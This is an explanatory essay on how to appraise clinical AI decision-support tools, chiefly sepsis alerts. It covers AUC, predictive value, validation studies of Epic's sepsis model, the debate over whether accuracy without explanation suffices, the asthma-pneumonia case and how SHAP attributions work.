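Even good results in a prospective study don't show that a system helps patients, because a correct alert makes no difference if the doctor has already noticed the problem or has stopped reading alerts. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to randomly assign patients, wards or hospitals to care with or without the system and compare deaths, complications or time in hospital. One of the German students Funer and colleagues interviewed named fewer complications and shorter operations as the benefits to look for. Some students also wanted researchers to repeat the evaluation after a hospital had adopted a system, in case people changed how they worked with it.

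This evidence applies only to the use that researchers tested. *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Mingels, 2026) gives the example of INFLUENCE, a Dutch tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have finished curative treatment. When others used it to choose the initial treatment, it led to inadequate recommendations. In GRADE's terms, the evidence for INFLUENCE was indirect for that decision.

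### What an accuracy figure measures

Researchers most often publish a model's accuracy as the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For every possible alert threshold, the curve plots the share of sepsis cases the model catches against the share of other patients it flags by mistake. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1.

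Suppose two patients with sepsis have scores of 30 and 12, and three without it have scores of 20, 8 and 5. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't. The patient with sepsis has the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83.

The AUC measures discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. It does not measure calibration, which is how accurate the predicted risks are. If the developers divided every score by ten, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but any risk the doctor read from the screen would be ten times too low. The sepsis model that Dutta and colleagues studied gives scores from 0 to 100, and they warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk.

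A doctor who gets an alert needs to know how likely it is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It depends on the sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases the alert catches), the specificity (the share of other patients it correctly leaves alone) and the prevalence (how common sepsis is among the patients it monitors):

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

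Take an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and use it on 1,000 patients in two different wards.

| | 5% have sepsis | 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 50 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 40 | 160 |
| False alerts | 95 | 80 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 67% |

The software is identical, but an alert on the first ward is probably wrong and one on the second is probably right. The same effect occurs with real alerts. *Assessing the value of a real-time electronic screening algorithm* reports a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 89% for an emergency department alert for severe sepsis. About 3.2% of the patients admitted had the condition, and the positive predictive value was 19%, which matches the formula.

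So the doctor needs a figure for patients like hers. In the hospitals that Dutta and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in 10% of patients admitted through the emergency department and 2.2% of those admitted after a planned operation. The alert in the table would be right about 47% of the time for the emergency admissions and about 15% for the planned-surgery admissions. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in both groups, and often they aren't.

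The reliability of an alert also depends on the threshold that triggers it. Aquino reports in the pathology magazine CAP Today that, by Epic's own figures, the company's sepsis tool had a positive predictive value of 16% at a threshold of 4% and 50% at a threshold of 40%. A higher threshold makes each alert more likely to be correct, but the tool then misses more patients with sepsis.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

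These kinds of evidence can differ widely, as the history of Epic Systems' sepsis model shows. The model runs inside the electronic health records that Epic sells. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model* says that Epic built it from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The first version was a form of logistic regression, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

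*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine, of which 2,552 (7%) involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. With the alert threshold at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). About 12% of the flagged stays (843) involved sepsis, so clinicians would have had to assess eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

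The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time under ordinary care, or one such patient for every 38 alerts.

Karandeep Singh, who worked on the study, attributes the gap between the two AUCs to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill differently. It also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh told the University of Michigan that the model therefore predicted which cases clinicians would recognise as sepsis, and when. His team excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. He said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients.

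Epic disagreed. In a statement that TechTarget published, a spokesperson said that the study had chosen a threshold that flags many patients, that hospitals have to fine-tune the model before using it, and that doctors might otherwise have missed the 183 patients. The threshold argument is weak. According to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions, a score of 6 was within the range that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but could not have caught any of the missed cases, and the AUC covers all thresholds. The fine-tuning argument is harder to judge. Dutta and colleagues note that the first version had fixed weights, which seems to have left hospitals little to adjust besides the threshold and how the alert appeared.

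Michigan's result was poor, but some others were worse. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first version. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of cases in two county emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, which are the hospitals with the most to gain from a good warning.

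The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports an analysis of the tool's scores for 77,000 adults, nearly 5% of whom had sepsis. The AUC was 0.87 over the whole hospital stay. It fell to 0.62 when the researchers counted only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to chance, when they counted only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the data in the model reflected clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. A doctor who has just ordered tests and then sees a high score could therefore mistake it for an independent second opinion, even though her own orders had helped to produce it.

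### Version 2

Epic's second version, released in 2022, is a gradient-boosted tree model, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86, and this time outside tests largely matched those figures.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient encounters, 7,401 of them involving sepsis, at four US health systems that had each fine-tuned the model. To compare the sites, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

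| | University of Michigan | Oregon Health & Science University | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis, after exclusions | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score at which the model caught 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14%. The second version was better at every site. Its AUCs were still about 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

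A score of 20 would have triggered an alert in Michigan and nowhere else, so a doctor who changes hospitals cannot rely on her old sense of which scores are worrying. Sepsis was more than twice as common in Michigan as at MetroHealth, yet an alert in Michigan was less likely to be right because the model's specificity was so much lower there. A hospital therefore cannot judge how reliable its alerts will be from local prevalence alone. It has to test the system on its own patients, as Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend, and they note that many hospitals introduce sepsis tools without doing so.

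Their results probably overstate the second version's performance somewhat. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient had no blood count yet, which removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases from the test. Their definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody treated did not count as a miss. The alerts were also live, so an alert could have helped a patient meet that definition by prompting a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. The researchers considered this and found that sepsis rates had not risen after the hospitals switched versions.

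The model's measured accuracy also depends on whether researchers count hospital stays or individual predictions. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies reduce a whole stay to its highest score. Tuttle and colleagues, in a preprint, did the calculation both ways for 31,951 stays at three Massachusetts hospitals that had not fine-tuned the model. Counted by stay, the AUC was 0.86 and 14.5% of alerts were right. Counted by individual prediction over the following eight hours, the AUC was 0.62 and 4% of alerts were right. The usual method picks out the highest score shortly before sepsis began, which clinicians can't do at the bedside because they don't know when it will begin. Hospitals also often mute alerts for a time after each one to spare their staff, so an early false alert could silence a later correct one. When the researchers simulated muting alerts for eight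 hours, the AUC dropped to 0.53.

The definition of sepsis can change the result just as much. Dutta and colleagues ran a locally trained second version silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham system and scored it against three standard definitions. The AUC was 0.89 under the research definition, 0.94 under the hospital quality-reporting definition and 0.85 under the public health surveillance definition. Among the 9,704 patients admitted after a planned operation, the AUCs were 0.84, 0.91 and 0.60. For a surgical patient like the woman with the new hip, the model looks anywhere from excellent to only slightly better than chance, depending on the definition. Only 55 cases in that group met the quality-reporting definition, so some of these differences are based on small numbers.

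### Does anyone do better?

None of the validation studies measured whether patients benefited from the alerts, but a randomised trial did. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues at MetroHealth first ran Epic's tool in the background, as their slides for the Ohio Hospital Association (2021) show. They then tested it in the emergency department, before Epic had released the second version. In the trial, the alert went to a pharmacist as well. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review from August 2026, reports the results for 598 patients with sepsis. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the other group. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 in the other group. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reports that neither deaths nor length of stay differed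 significantly.

The same generation of software that did badly in Michigan was part of a programme that apparently helped patients in Cleveland. The pharmacist may have made much of the difference, since the trial tested the pharmacist and the software together. The software may also have suited this hospital, where the second version later achieved its highest AUC. A panel using GRADE would start the trial at high certainty, then probably mark it down because it was small and results from one hospital may not apply elsewhere.

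There is little other randomised evidence. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* found four studies of AI for sepsis, two of them randomised. The other randomised trial, from a Thai hospital, used different software and assigned groups of patients. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%. This is a measure of care, and the evidence that treating early benefits patients is of very low certainty. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, covered 11 studies of machine-learning alerts. Only three went beyond accuracy to examine what happened in real care, and of those only the Thai trial was randomised.

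Some of the most impressive results come from studies without randomisation. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* discusses TREWS, an early warning system studied in five hospitals. Among 6,877 patients with sepsis, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But wards that respond quickly may also give better care in other ways, which could explain some of the difference. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where an alert system was in place. Hospitals often retrain staff and revise procedures when they install an alert system, so comparing outcomes before and after cannot isolate the system's effect.

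One attempt to fill the gap is SEPTIC, a pair of trials of pop-up alerts. Veeva's registration record, *Sepsis electronic prompting for timely intervention and care for emergency department patients*, states that hospitals use such tools widely but that it is unknown whether they improve sepsis care. These counts cover only sepsis, and other fields may have more or fewer trials. But Dutta and colleagues describe Epic's model as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care, and the only randomised evidence for it in either review comes from 598 patients at one hospital.

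### What researchers should report

A doctor can appraise a study only if its authors report what they did. Three sets of reporting guidelines cover different stages of research on AI systems.

- TRIPOD+AI is for studies that build or test a prediction model. It asks where the data came from, who the patients were, how the researchers defined the outcome and handled missing data, and how well the model discriminated and was calibrated.
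- DECIDE-AI is for small, early studies in live care. It asks how clinicians used the system, what errors and safety problems occurred and whether the developers changed anything along the way.
- CONSORT-AI is for randomised trials. It asks which version of the software the researchers tested, what data went into it, what skills its users needed, how its output entered into decisions and how the researchers analysed its errors.

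Both large 2026 studies of the second version of Epic's sepsis model followed the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline, and readers can see which patients the researchers excluded and how they defined sepsis. But a fully reported study can still be weak, and Mingels notes that many developers don't follow the guidelines.

Complete reports can also be hard for clinicians to use. The Dutch clinicians Mingels interviewed found parts of an example TRIPOD+AI checklist overwhelming and too technical. They struggled with the AUC, but the checklist made them more aware of the balance between patients with and without the outcome in the developers' data, which they considered very important. Mingels also showed them two shorter formats, Model Cards and Model Facts, which borrows from the fact boxes for drugs, but none of the three formats was sufficient alone.

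### Where explanations fit in

Evidence-based medicine requires someone to produce the research, and its fourth step requires the facts about the patient. It does not require an AI system to explain itself, though people sometimes say it does. It gives little weight to explanations of how things work. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine puts reasoning from mechanisms at the lowest of its five levels of evidence, well below randomised trials.

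Doctors used to give certain drugs to heart attack survivors who had extra heartbeats. The extra beats were a sign of danger and the drugs suppressed them, so the reasoning seemed sound. When researchers finally tested the drugs in a large randomised trial, published in 1991, more patients died on them than on placebo.

An account of how a model weighed the woman's pulse and white cell count describes software rather than a disease, but it has the same weakness as a theory about heart rhythm. It can be clear, plausible and medically sensible even when the alert is wrong. By the standards of evidence-based medicine, a doctor who asks for a trial is asking for stronger evidence than a doctor who asks how the model works. The next section covers the dispute over whether a trial is enough for someone who has to act on a single recommendation.

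Epic's first version supports both doctors to some extent. The company told TechTarget that administrators could see the full formula and all the inputs. That access did not reveal that the model would miss two thirds of the sepsis cases in Michigan. Researchers had to compare its alerts with patients' outcomes to find that out. But the inputs included antibiotics, as Wong, Currey and colleagues point out, and a doctor who saw that on the list would have had good reason to ask whether the alert could warn her of anything she hadn't already begun to treat.

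## Is proof that a system works enough without an account of how it works?

Philosophers, doctors and computer scientists have not settled whether proof that a clinical AI works is enough. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications that argue for or against requiring explanations and found neither a consensus nor a trend over the six years the publications span. They name a figurehead for each side. The philosopher Alex London puts accuracy above explanation, while Luciano Floridi would add explanation to the four established principles of medical ethics (respect for autonomy, justice, doing good and avoiding harm).

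The two sides are often talking about different decisions. Evidence that justifies a hospital's decision to adopt a sepsis system for thousands of patients may still leave a doctor unsure whether to follow one alert about a 70-year-old woman.

### The comparison with drugs

London's argument, from 2019, is mainly about adoption:

1. Doctors may use a treatment that good trials support, even if nobody knows how it works.
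2. An AI system is like a treatment in this respect.
3. So doctors may use an AI system that good tests support, even if nobody can say how it works.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Psychiatrists prescribe lithium without knowing why it steadies mood. In *Believing in black boxes*, McCoy, Brenna and Chen (2021) likewise argue that machine learning need not be explainable to be evidence-based, and they point to paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and stomach surgery for obesity. Pierce and colleagues add that citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors from scurvy before anyone understood why. They also describe a failure like that of the heart rhythm drugs. Doctors gave dopamine to protect the kidneys because it increases urine output, until trials associated it with more kidney injury and more deaths.

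*The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) calls this a consistency argument, because it holds AI to the same standard of evidence as other medical interventions. It groups London with Durán and Jongsma, who base trust in a system on the reliability of the process that produces its output. On this view, a doctor can know something from a source that is usually right without understanding how the source works. But according to Pierce and colleagues, Durán and Jongsma think that giving up explanation altogether would reduce trust so much that it would defeat much of the purpose of medical AI.

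Critics mostly dispute the second premise. A drug such as aspirin works the same way from year to year, but Pierce and colleagues quote the objection that many algorithms change as they receive new data. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records, as Epic's customers can, has a version that nobody else has tested.

Test results also transfer less well between hospitals for an AI model than for a drug. A drug acts on the body, and bodies in two hospitals are much alike. A model's output also depends on the cameras, the laboratory and what the staff write down. A critic quoted by Blackman and Veerapen gives the example of a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than specialists during its development, but could not grade many of the photographs taken in a Thai hospital because the lighting was so poor. The difference between drugs and models is one of degree. Drug trials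 often exclude the oldest and sickest patients, so their results may not apply to those patients.

Another difference is that a drug comes with a leaflet that lists its known side effects and says who should not take it. A developer could write a similar list of patients for whom a model tends to fail, but only after testing it on enough of them. A model's failures are also harder to notice than a drug's side effects. A rash appears on the patient who took the tablet, but when software misses a case of sepsis, the patient gets sicker and people may not connect this with the missing alert.

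AI models are also harder to monitor than drugs. If doctors in one country report that a drug damages the liver, doctors everywhere can use the warning, because the tablets are identical. A report that a sepsis model has started to miss cases in one hospital may be of little use to another, which has its own threshold, its own patients and perhaps its own version of the model, so each hospital has to keep checking how the model performs there.

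All four differences between a model and a drug matter, but they are reasons for more testing, not for requiring explanations. Blackman and Veerapen make this point about transfer, arguing that a model that fails elsewhere has a problem with its quality or its training data, which open documentation can reveal, and that a model with a sensible-looking explanation can fail elsewhere too. One critic objects that a doctor at least knows her own reasons for prescribing lithium, and would hold back if the trials had included few patients like hers. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare her patient with the people in a model's training data in the same way.

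A blood test may be a better comparison than a drug, because an AI recommendation is also information about a patient. In *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare*, Amann, Blasimme and colleagues (2020) point out that doctors know which chemical reactions a laboratory test uses but cannot explain why one patient's result came out as it did. They therefore distinguish explaining how a system reaches conclusions in general from explaining a single prediction. No one asks laboratories for the second kind of explanation, but Amann and colleagues want it for riskier uses of AI, because AI can often provide it and because an unusual pattern of factors may reveal a false prediction.

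### Does requiring explanations cost accuracy?

London also warns that patients may suffer if hospitals prefer a less accurate system because they can understand it. Blackman and Veerapen turn this into a mathematical argument. Let A be all the possible algorithms for a task, and E the explainable ones among them. Since every member of E is also in A,

best performance in E ≤ best performance in A

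A rule that allows only explainable algorithms can't improve on the best possible algorithm and may exclude it. But hospitals choose among the few systems that developers have built, and the most accurate of these may well be explainable. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Amann and colleagues cite, thinks the apparent trade-off between accuracy and explanation comes from poor modelling. And if doctors ignore a bare score but act on the same score when it comes with reasons, the explanation could improve care without changing the AUC.

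### Asthma and pneumonia

Both sides cite the same case. In the mid-1990s, a large US project tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for low-risk patients because hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project and reanalyses one of its datasets, which has 46 items of information on each of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.9%) died.

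Neural networks were the most accurate models, beating logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on this dataset and by 0.86 to 0.77 on another. Researchers on the project were also testing a less accurate method that learned readable if-then rules. Caruana (2017) recalls in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that this method produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

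The team asked the project's doctors about the rule. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk in pneumonia, but they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early. Hospitals usually admitted them, often straight to intensive care, and treated them aggressively, so they died less often than other patients. Using a model that had learned this pattern to help decide whom to send home could have deprived patients with asthma of the care that had kept them alive.

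The team was sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining them without the asthmatic patients. But they decided not to use the networks because they could not find out what else needed correcting. For example, if pregnant women had also received extra care, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but as a single weight that they could change from negative to positive.

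Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer model to the data. It adds up a separate curve for each item, such as age or temperature, plus a few terms for pairs of items, so a doctor can look at every part. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees. In this case, the readable model was at least as accurate as the unreadable ones. It learned the asthma pattern again, and it also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. Caruana later added heart disease to the list. He thinks the original neural network had probably learned about chest pain and heart disease too, but nobody knew because the rule-learning method produced no rules about them.

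### What would have caught the error?

More testing on stored records would not have revealed the error, because the asthmatic patients in the test data had also received intensive care and survived, so the model's predictions for them were correct. Caruana (2022) notes in slides for a talk that a model is rewarded with high accuracy for predicting such patterns. External validation would probably have missed the error too, since other hospitals also treat asthmatic patients with pneumonia aggressively. This is a serious problem for the view that accuracy is sufficient proof.

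A readable model did catch it, but with some luck. The team read the rules of one model and inferred what a different one had learned. They noticed the asthma rule because it was the opposite of what doctors believe, and a false rule that sounded sensible would probably have got past them. They were also reading general rules, not an explanation of one patient's prediction. Caruana and colleagues' later work on hospital readmissions lists the six items that most raised the risk for each of three patients. A doctor with an asthmatic patient would not have found asthma on such a list, because the model counted it as lowering the risk.

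Explanations can also introduce errors. In *The risks of risk assessment*, van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) discuss a model that predicts the five-year risk of heart disease and stroke, built from the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes blood pressure medication, the predicted risk is 11%. If the user changes the entry to "no medication", it falls to 8%. A doctor who saw medication listed as raising the risk might consider stopping it. The prediction is probably higher with medication because people taking it had a history of high blood pressure, which the model did not include. In *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*, Lin, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) warn that, because of how such models are usually built, their predictions cannot be interpreted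 causally either.

A randomised trial could have exposed the asthma error only if the researchers had looked at asthmatic patients separately. A hypothetical trial might compare 10,000 patients under usual care with 10,000 similar patients whose doctors follow the model.

| | Patients in each group | Deaths under usual care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | 60 | 100 |
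| Without asthma | 9,000 | 990 | 945 |
| All | 10,000 | 1,050 | 1,045 |

The model appears to save five lives overall, but deaths among asthmatic patients rise by two thirds. Researchers could easily find this by checking asthmatic patients separately, but they would have to think to do so, and the patients would already have died. In a real trial, doctors might have protected many of these patients by admitting them despite the model's advice. The trial would then show that the model is safe when those doctors use it, but it may not be safe with doctors who trust it more.

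A causal analysis begins by asking what treatment the predicted risk assumes. Van Geloven and colleagues explain that a model that ignores treatment predicts the risk "under current care", which for patients with asthma included intensive care. Someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk at home. The project's researchers had assumed that a patient who was unlikely to die in hospital would also be unlikely to die at home. Anyone who questioned that assumption could have seen the danger for patients with asthma, chest pain or heart disease before training a model.

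The right figure is harder to produce because researchers need to know everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome, and they need enough similar patients who received each treatment. If doctors had admitted every asthmatic patient, the records would contain no data on asthmatic patients sent home. *From algorithms to action* (2022) explains that the control group of a randomised trial shows the risk without treatment, but few doctors would agree to send asthmatic patients home at random. Trials that randomly assign whole hospitals to use a model or not can show whether using it helps, but they cannot directly check this kind of prediction, because doctors in both groups still choose each patient's treatment.

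QRISK3, a model of heart disease and stroke risk that British general practitioners use to help decide who should take statins, has the same problem as the pneumonia project. Van Geloven and colleagues point out that its developers ignored statins that people started during the study. A person may therefore appear at low risk because similar people later took statins.

London draws a different lesson from the asthma case. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he says people see a bias in the model because they expect it to predict risk independently of current medical practice, though its data could not support such predictions. Caruana largely agrees, writing that the model would suit an insurer forecasting deaths under normal care and is wrong only for deciding whom to admit. As with the breast cancer tool INFLUENCE, evidence that the model worked for one use did not show that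 it worked for another, so the neural network's high AUC was no reason to adopt it.

Some also argue for explanations on grounds of fairness, because without them a bias against an ethnic or social group could remain hidden in the data. Blackman and Veerapen reply that biased data affect explainable models just as much and that researchers can test any model for bias. Researchers can do this by comparing a model's errors in different groups, but they have to know which groups to compare, and a readable model might help them find one they had not considered.

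### Following a recommendation for one patient

Even if the hospital has done all this and adopted a well-tested sepsis system, the doctor still has to decide about the woman with the new hip. Pierce and colleagues write that accuracy justifies using a system across a group of patients but cannot show when it is wrong about an individual.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* that current explanation methods fail in ways that can mislead decisions about individual patients. They recommend rigorous validation instead and advise against requiring explanations. HealthExec reports that Babic and co-authors use the term "ersatz understanding" for the false impression of understanding that such explanations can give.

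*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the Hastings Center Report, replies that even approximate explanations can help people understand how a system behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate together and help clinicians justify their decisions. A later section covers experiments on whether they do so in practice. But validation, the alternative that Ghassemi and colleagues recommend, cannot show that an individual decision is right either. A doctor might learn from it that one alert in four is right, but not whether the current alert is.

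The doctor feels the lack of an explanation most when she and the system disagree. Amann and colleagues argue that an explanation helps to resolve the disagreement, whichever of them is wrong. Some invented figures show how much this could help. Suppose the doctor is right about sepsis in 80 of 100 patients, the system is right in 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 26 patients, and the system will be right in 18 of those cases and the doctor in eight.

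If the doctor knows only the two accuracy rates, she does best to follow the system every time. She will be right about 90 patients, but her own judgement will make no difference. If an explanation showed her the eight disagreements in which she was right, she would be right about 98. But if it only made her confident enough to choose a side at random, she would be right about 85, fewer than without the explanation. So the argument from disagreement depends on whether explanations help doctors tell the disagreements in which they are right from those in which the system is right. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to do this.

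Even when the doctor and the system agree, she needs to know how much the alert adds to what she knows. Blackman and Veerapen argue that a clinician with other knowledge can still use it when a treatment recommendation is unexplained, and that a clinician without such knowledge could not assess an explanation anyway. The first part of this argument is incomplete, because a clinician can have other knowledge and still not know whether the recommendation adds anything to it. Suppose the doctor has already noticed the woman's fast pulse and high white cell count. If the alert is based on the same two findings, it should barely affect her judgment, but if it is based on a falling blood pressure that she has not seen, it should affect her judgment much more. A list of the inputs that mattered would help her distinguish these cases, even with no account of how the system combined them.

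Critics say that a doctor neglects her duty if she acts on even an accurate prediction without knowing its basis. Blackman and Veerapen respond by comparing AI with clinical guidelines, which doctors follow without checking every trial behind them. Few people call this negligent. However, a guideline states which patients it covers and why, so a doctor can check whether it covers her patient. To do the same with an AI system, she needs at least a description of whom its developers tested it on and for what purpose. Babic and co-authors also doubt that explanations improve accountability much, because a system may have several components, each a black box.

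Pierce and colleagues take a middle position on responsibility. They argue that in daily practice a doctor is usually justified in using a system that is more accurate than any other tool she has, because she could not do her job if she had to understand every mechanism. They value causal explanation mainly because it can help future patients. Sepsis, for example, can injure the kidneys, and patients with injured kidneys die more often. But a drug that protected the kidneys perfectly might save few lives if sepsis also kills in other ways. An accurate prediction of death does not show which of these ways matters most, so it is little help in finding a better treatment.

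The doctor may also owe the patient an explanation. Some people quoted by Blackman and Veerapen say that patients cannot make a free choice about a recommendation whose basis nobody can describe, and that understanding a distressing diagnosis gives them some dignity. Blackman and Veerapen answer that patients already consent to treatment for idiopathic diseases, which have no known cause. That answer is convincing about causes. But a doctor who diagnoses an idiopathic disease can still say which findings led her to it and what she has ruled out, and a patient who wanted to question the diagnosis would start with that explanation.

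Amann and colleagues conclude that good performance is sufficient on its own only when no explanation is possible. This rule would be sensible if explanations could only help or make no difference, but it is much less safe if a poor explanation can leave the doctor right about 85 patients instead of 90.

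## Can an AI system show how it reached a recommendation for this patient?

A separate program usually explains a learned model. It may estimate how much each test result contributed to a patient's risk score, colour part of an image, find similar patients or work out what would have changed the result. A few models are simple enough for a doctor to read directly, and an LLM can write its own explanation. These methods provide different kinds of information, so a doctor needs to know which one produced the explanation on her screen.

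### Dividing a risk among its factors

Feature attribution divides a prediction among the model's inputs, which computer scientists call features. SHAP, the method most of the German heart specialists preferred, does this with a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing a team's winnings among its players. *Integration of Multi-Omics in AI-Based Models for Predictive Oncology* describes SHAP as by far the most widely used attribution technique in medicine.

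Suppose a sepsis model uses only age and blood lactate, and predicts a 30% risk for the 70-year-old woman with the new hip. SHAP requires a comparison patient, here a 50-year-old with normal lactate and a predicted risk of 10%. The program runs the model on two invented patients. A 50-year-old with the woman's high lactate gets 18%, and a 70-year-old with normal lactate gets 12%. The share of the 20-point rise attributed to lactate depends on which factor the program changes first.

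| Order of changes | Lactate adds | Age adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate first, then age | 18 − 10 = 8 points | 30 − 18 = 12 points |
| Age first, then lactate | 30 − 12 = 18 points | 12 − 10 = 2 points |
| Average | 13 points | 7 points |

SHAP uses the average, so lactate gets 13 points and age gets 7, which add up to 20. For n factors, the general formula is

credit for factor i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

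S is a group of factors that does not include i, and |S| is the number of factors in it. The term v(S) is the predicted risk when the factors in S have the patient's values and all others have the comparison values, so the second bracket is the change in predicted risk when i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. The sign Σ means that the results for every such group are added together. With two factors, lactate can be added to either an empty group or one that contains age. Each case has a weight of ½, so lactate's credit is ½ × 8 + ½ × 18 = 13.

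The result shows the doctor which entries to check again. The doctor might find, for example, that the lactate sample was taken before the operation. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, which applies SHAP to a model that predicts the care patients will need after hospital, recommends explanations partly because they identify data to review before the final decision.

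However, the doctor cannot see from "lactate +13, age +7" that high lactate adds many more points in this model when the patient is older. High lactate alone adds 8 points and age alone adds 2. The other 10 appear only when both are present, and SHAP splits them equally between the two factors.

The figures also show what affects the model's prediction, not what causes the illness. Lactate often builds up when tissues get too little oxygen, so it is usually a sign of the problem rather than its cause. A drug that only lowered the woman's lactate would reduce her predicted risk to 12% but leave her just as ill.

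### Why attributions vary

Real models have many more inputs. Just 20 inputs give over a million groups to try, so most programs try only a sample of them. They also compare the patient with a set of other patients instead of just one, and the choice of set changes the figures. The woman's lactate raises her risk when she is compared with healthy 50-year-olds, but might lower it when she is compared with patients in septic shock. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that the "average" patient in the data may not represent typical clinical cases, and that SHAP explanations can be unstable for patients near a decision threshold.

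Explanations can differ from one run to the next even when the model and the patient stay the same. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) reports that repeated runs on a single high-confidence credit decision gave substantially different explanations. In its other experiments, the top-ranked factors could change while the sizes of the contributions looked stable, which matters if the doctor's screen shows only the top three. Overlapping tests in medical records are another problem. Creatinine and urea, for example, both tend to rise when the kidneys fail. According to *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology*, SHAP divides the shared contribution of such factors arbitrarily, so a low figure for creatinine doesn't necessarily mean that kidney function was unimportant.

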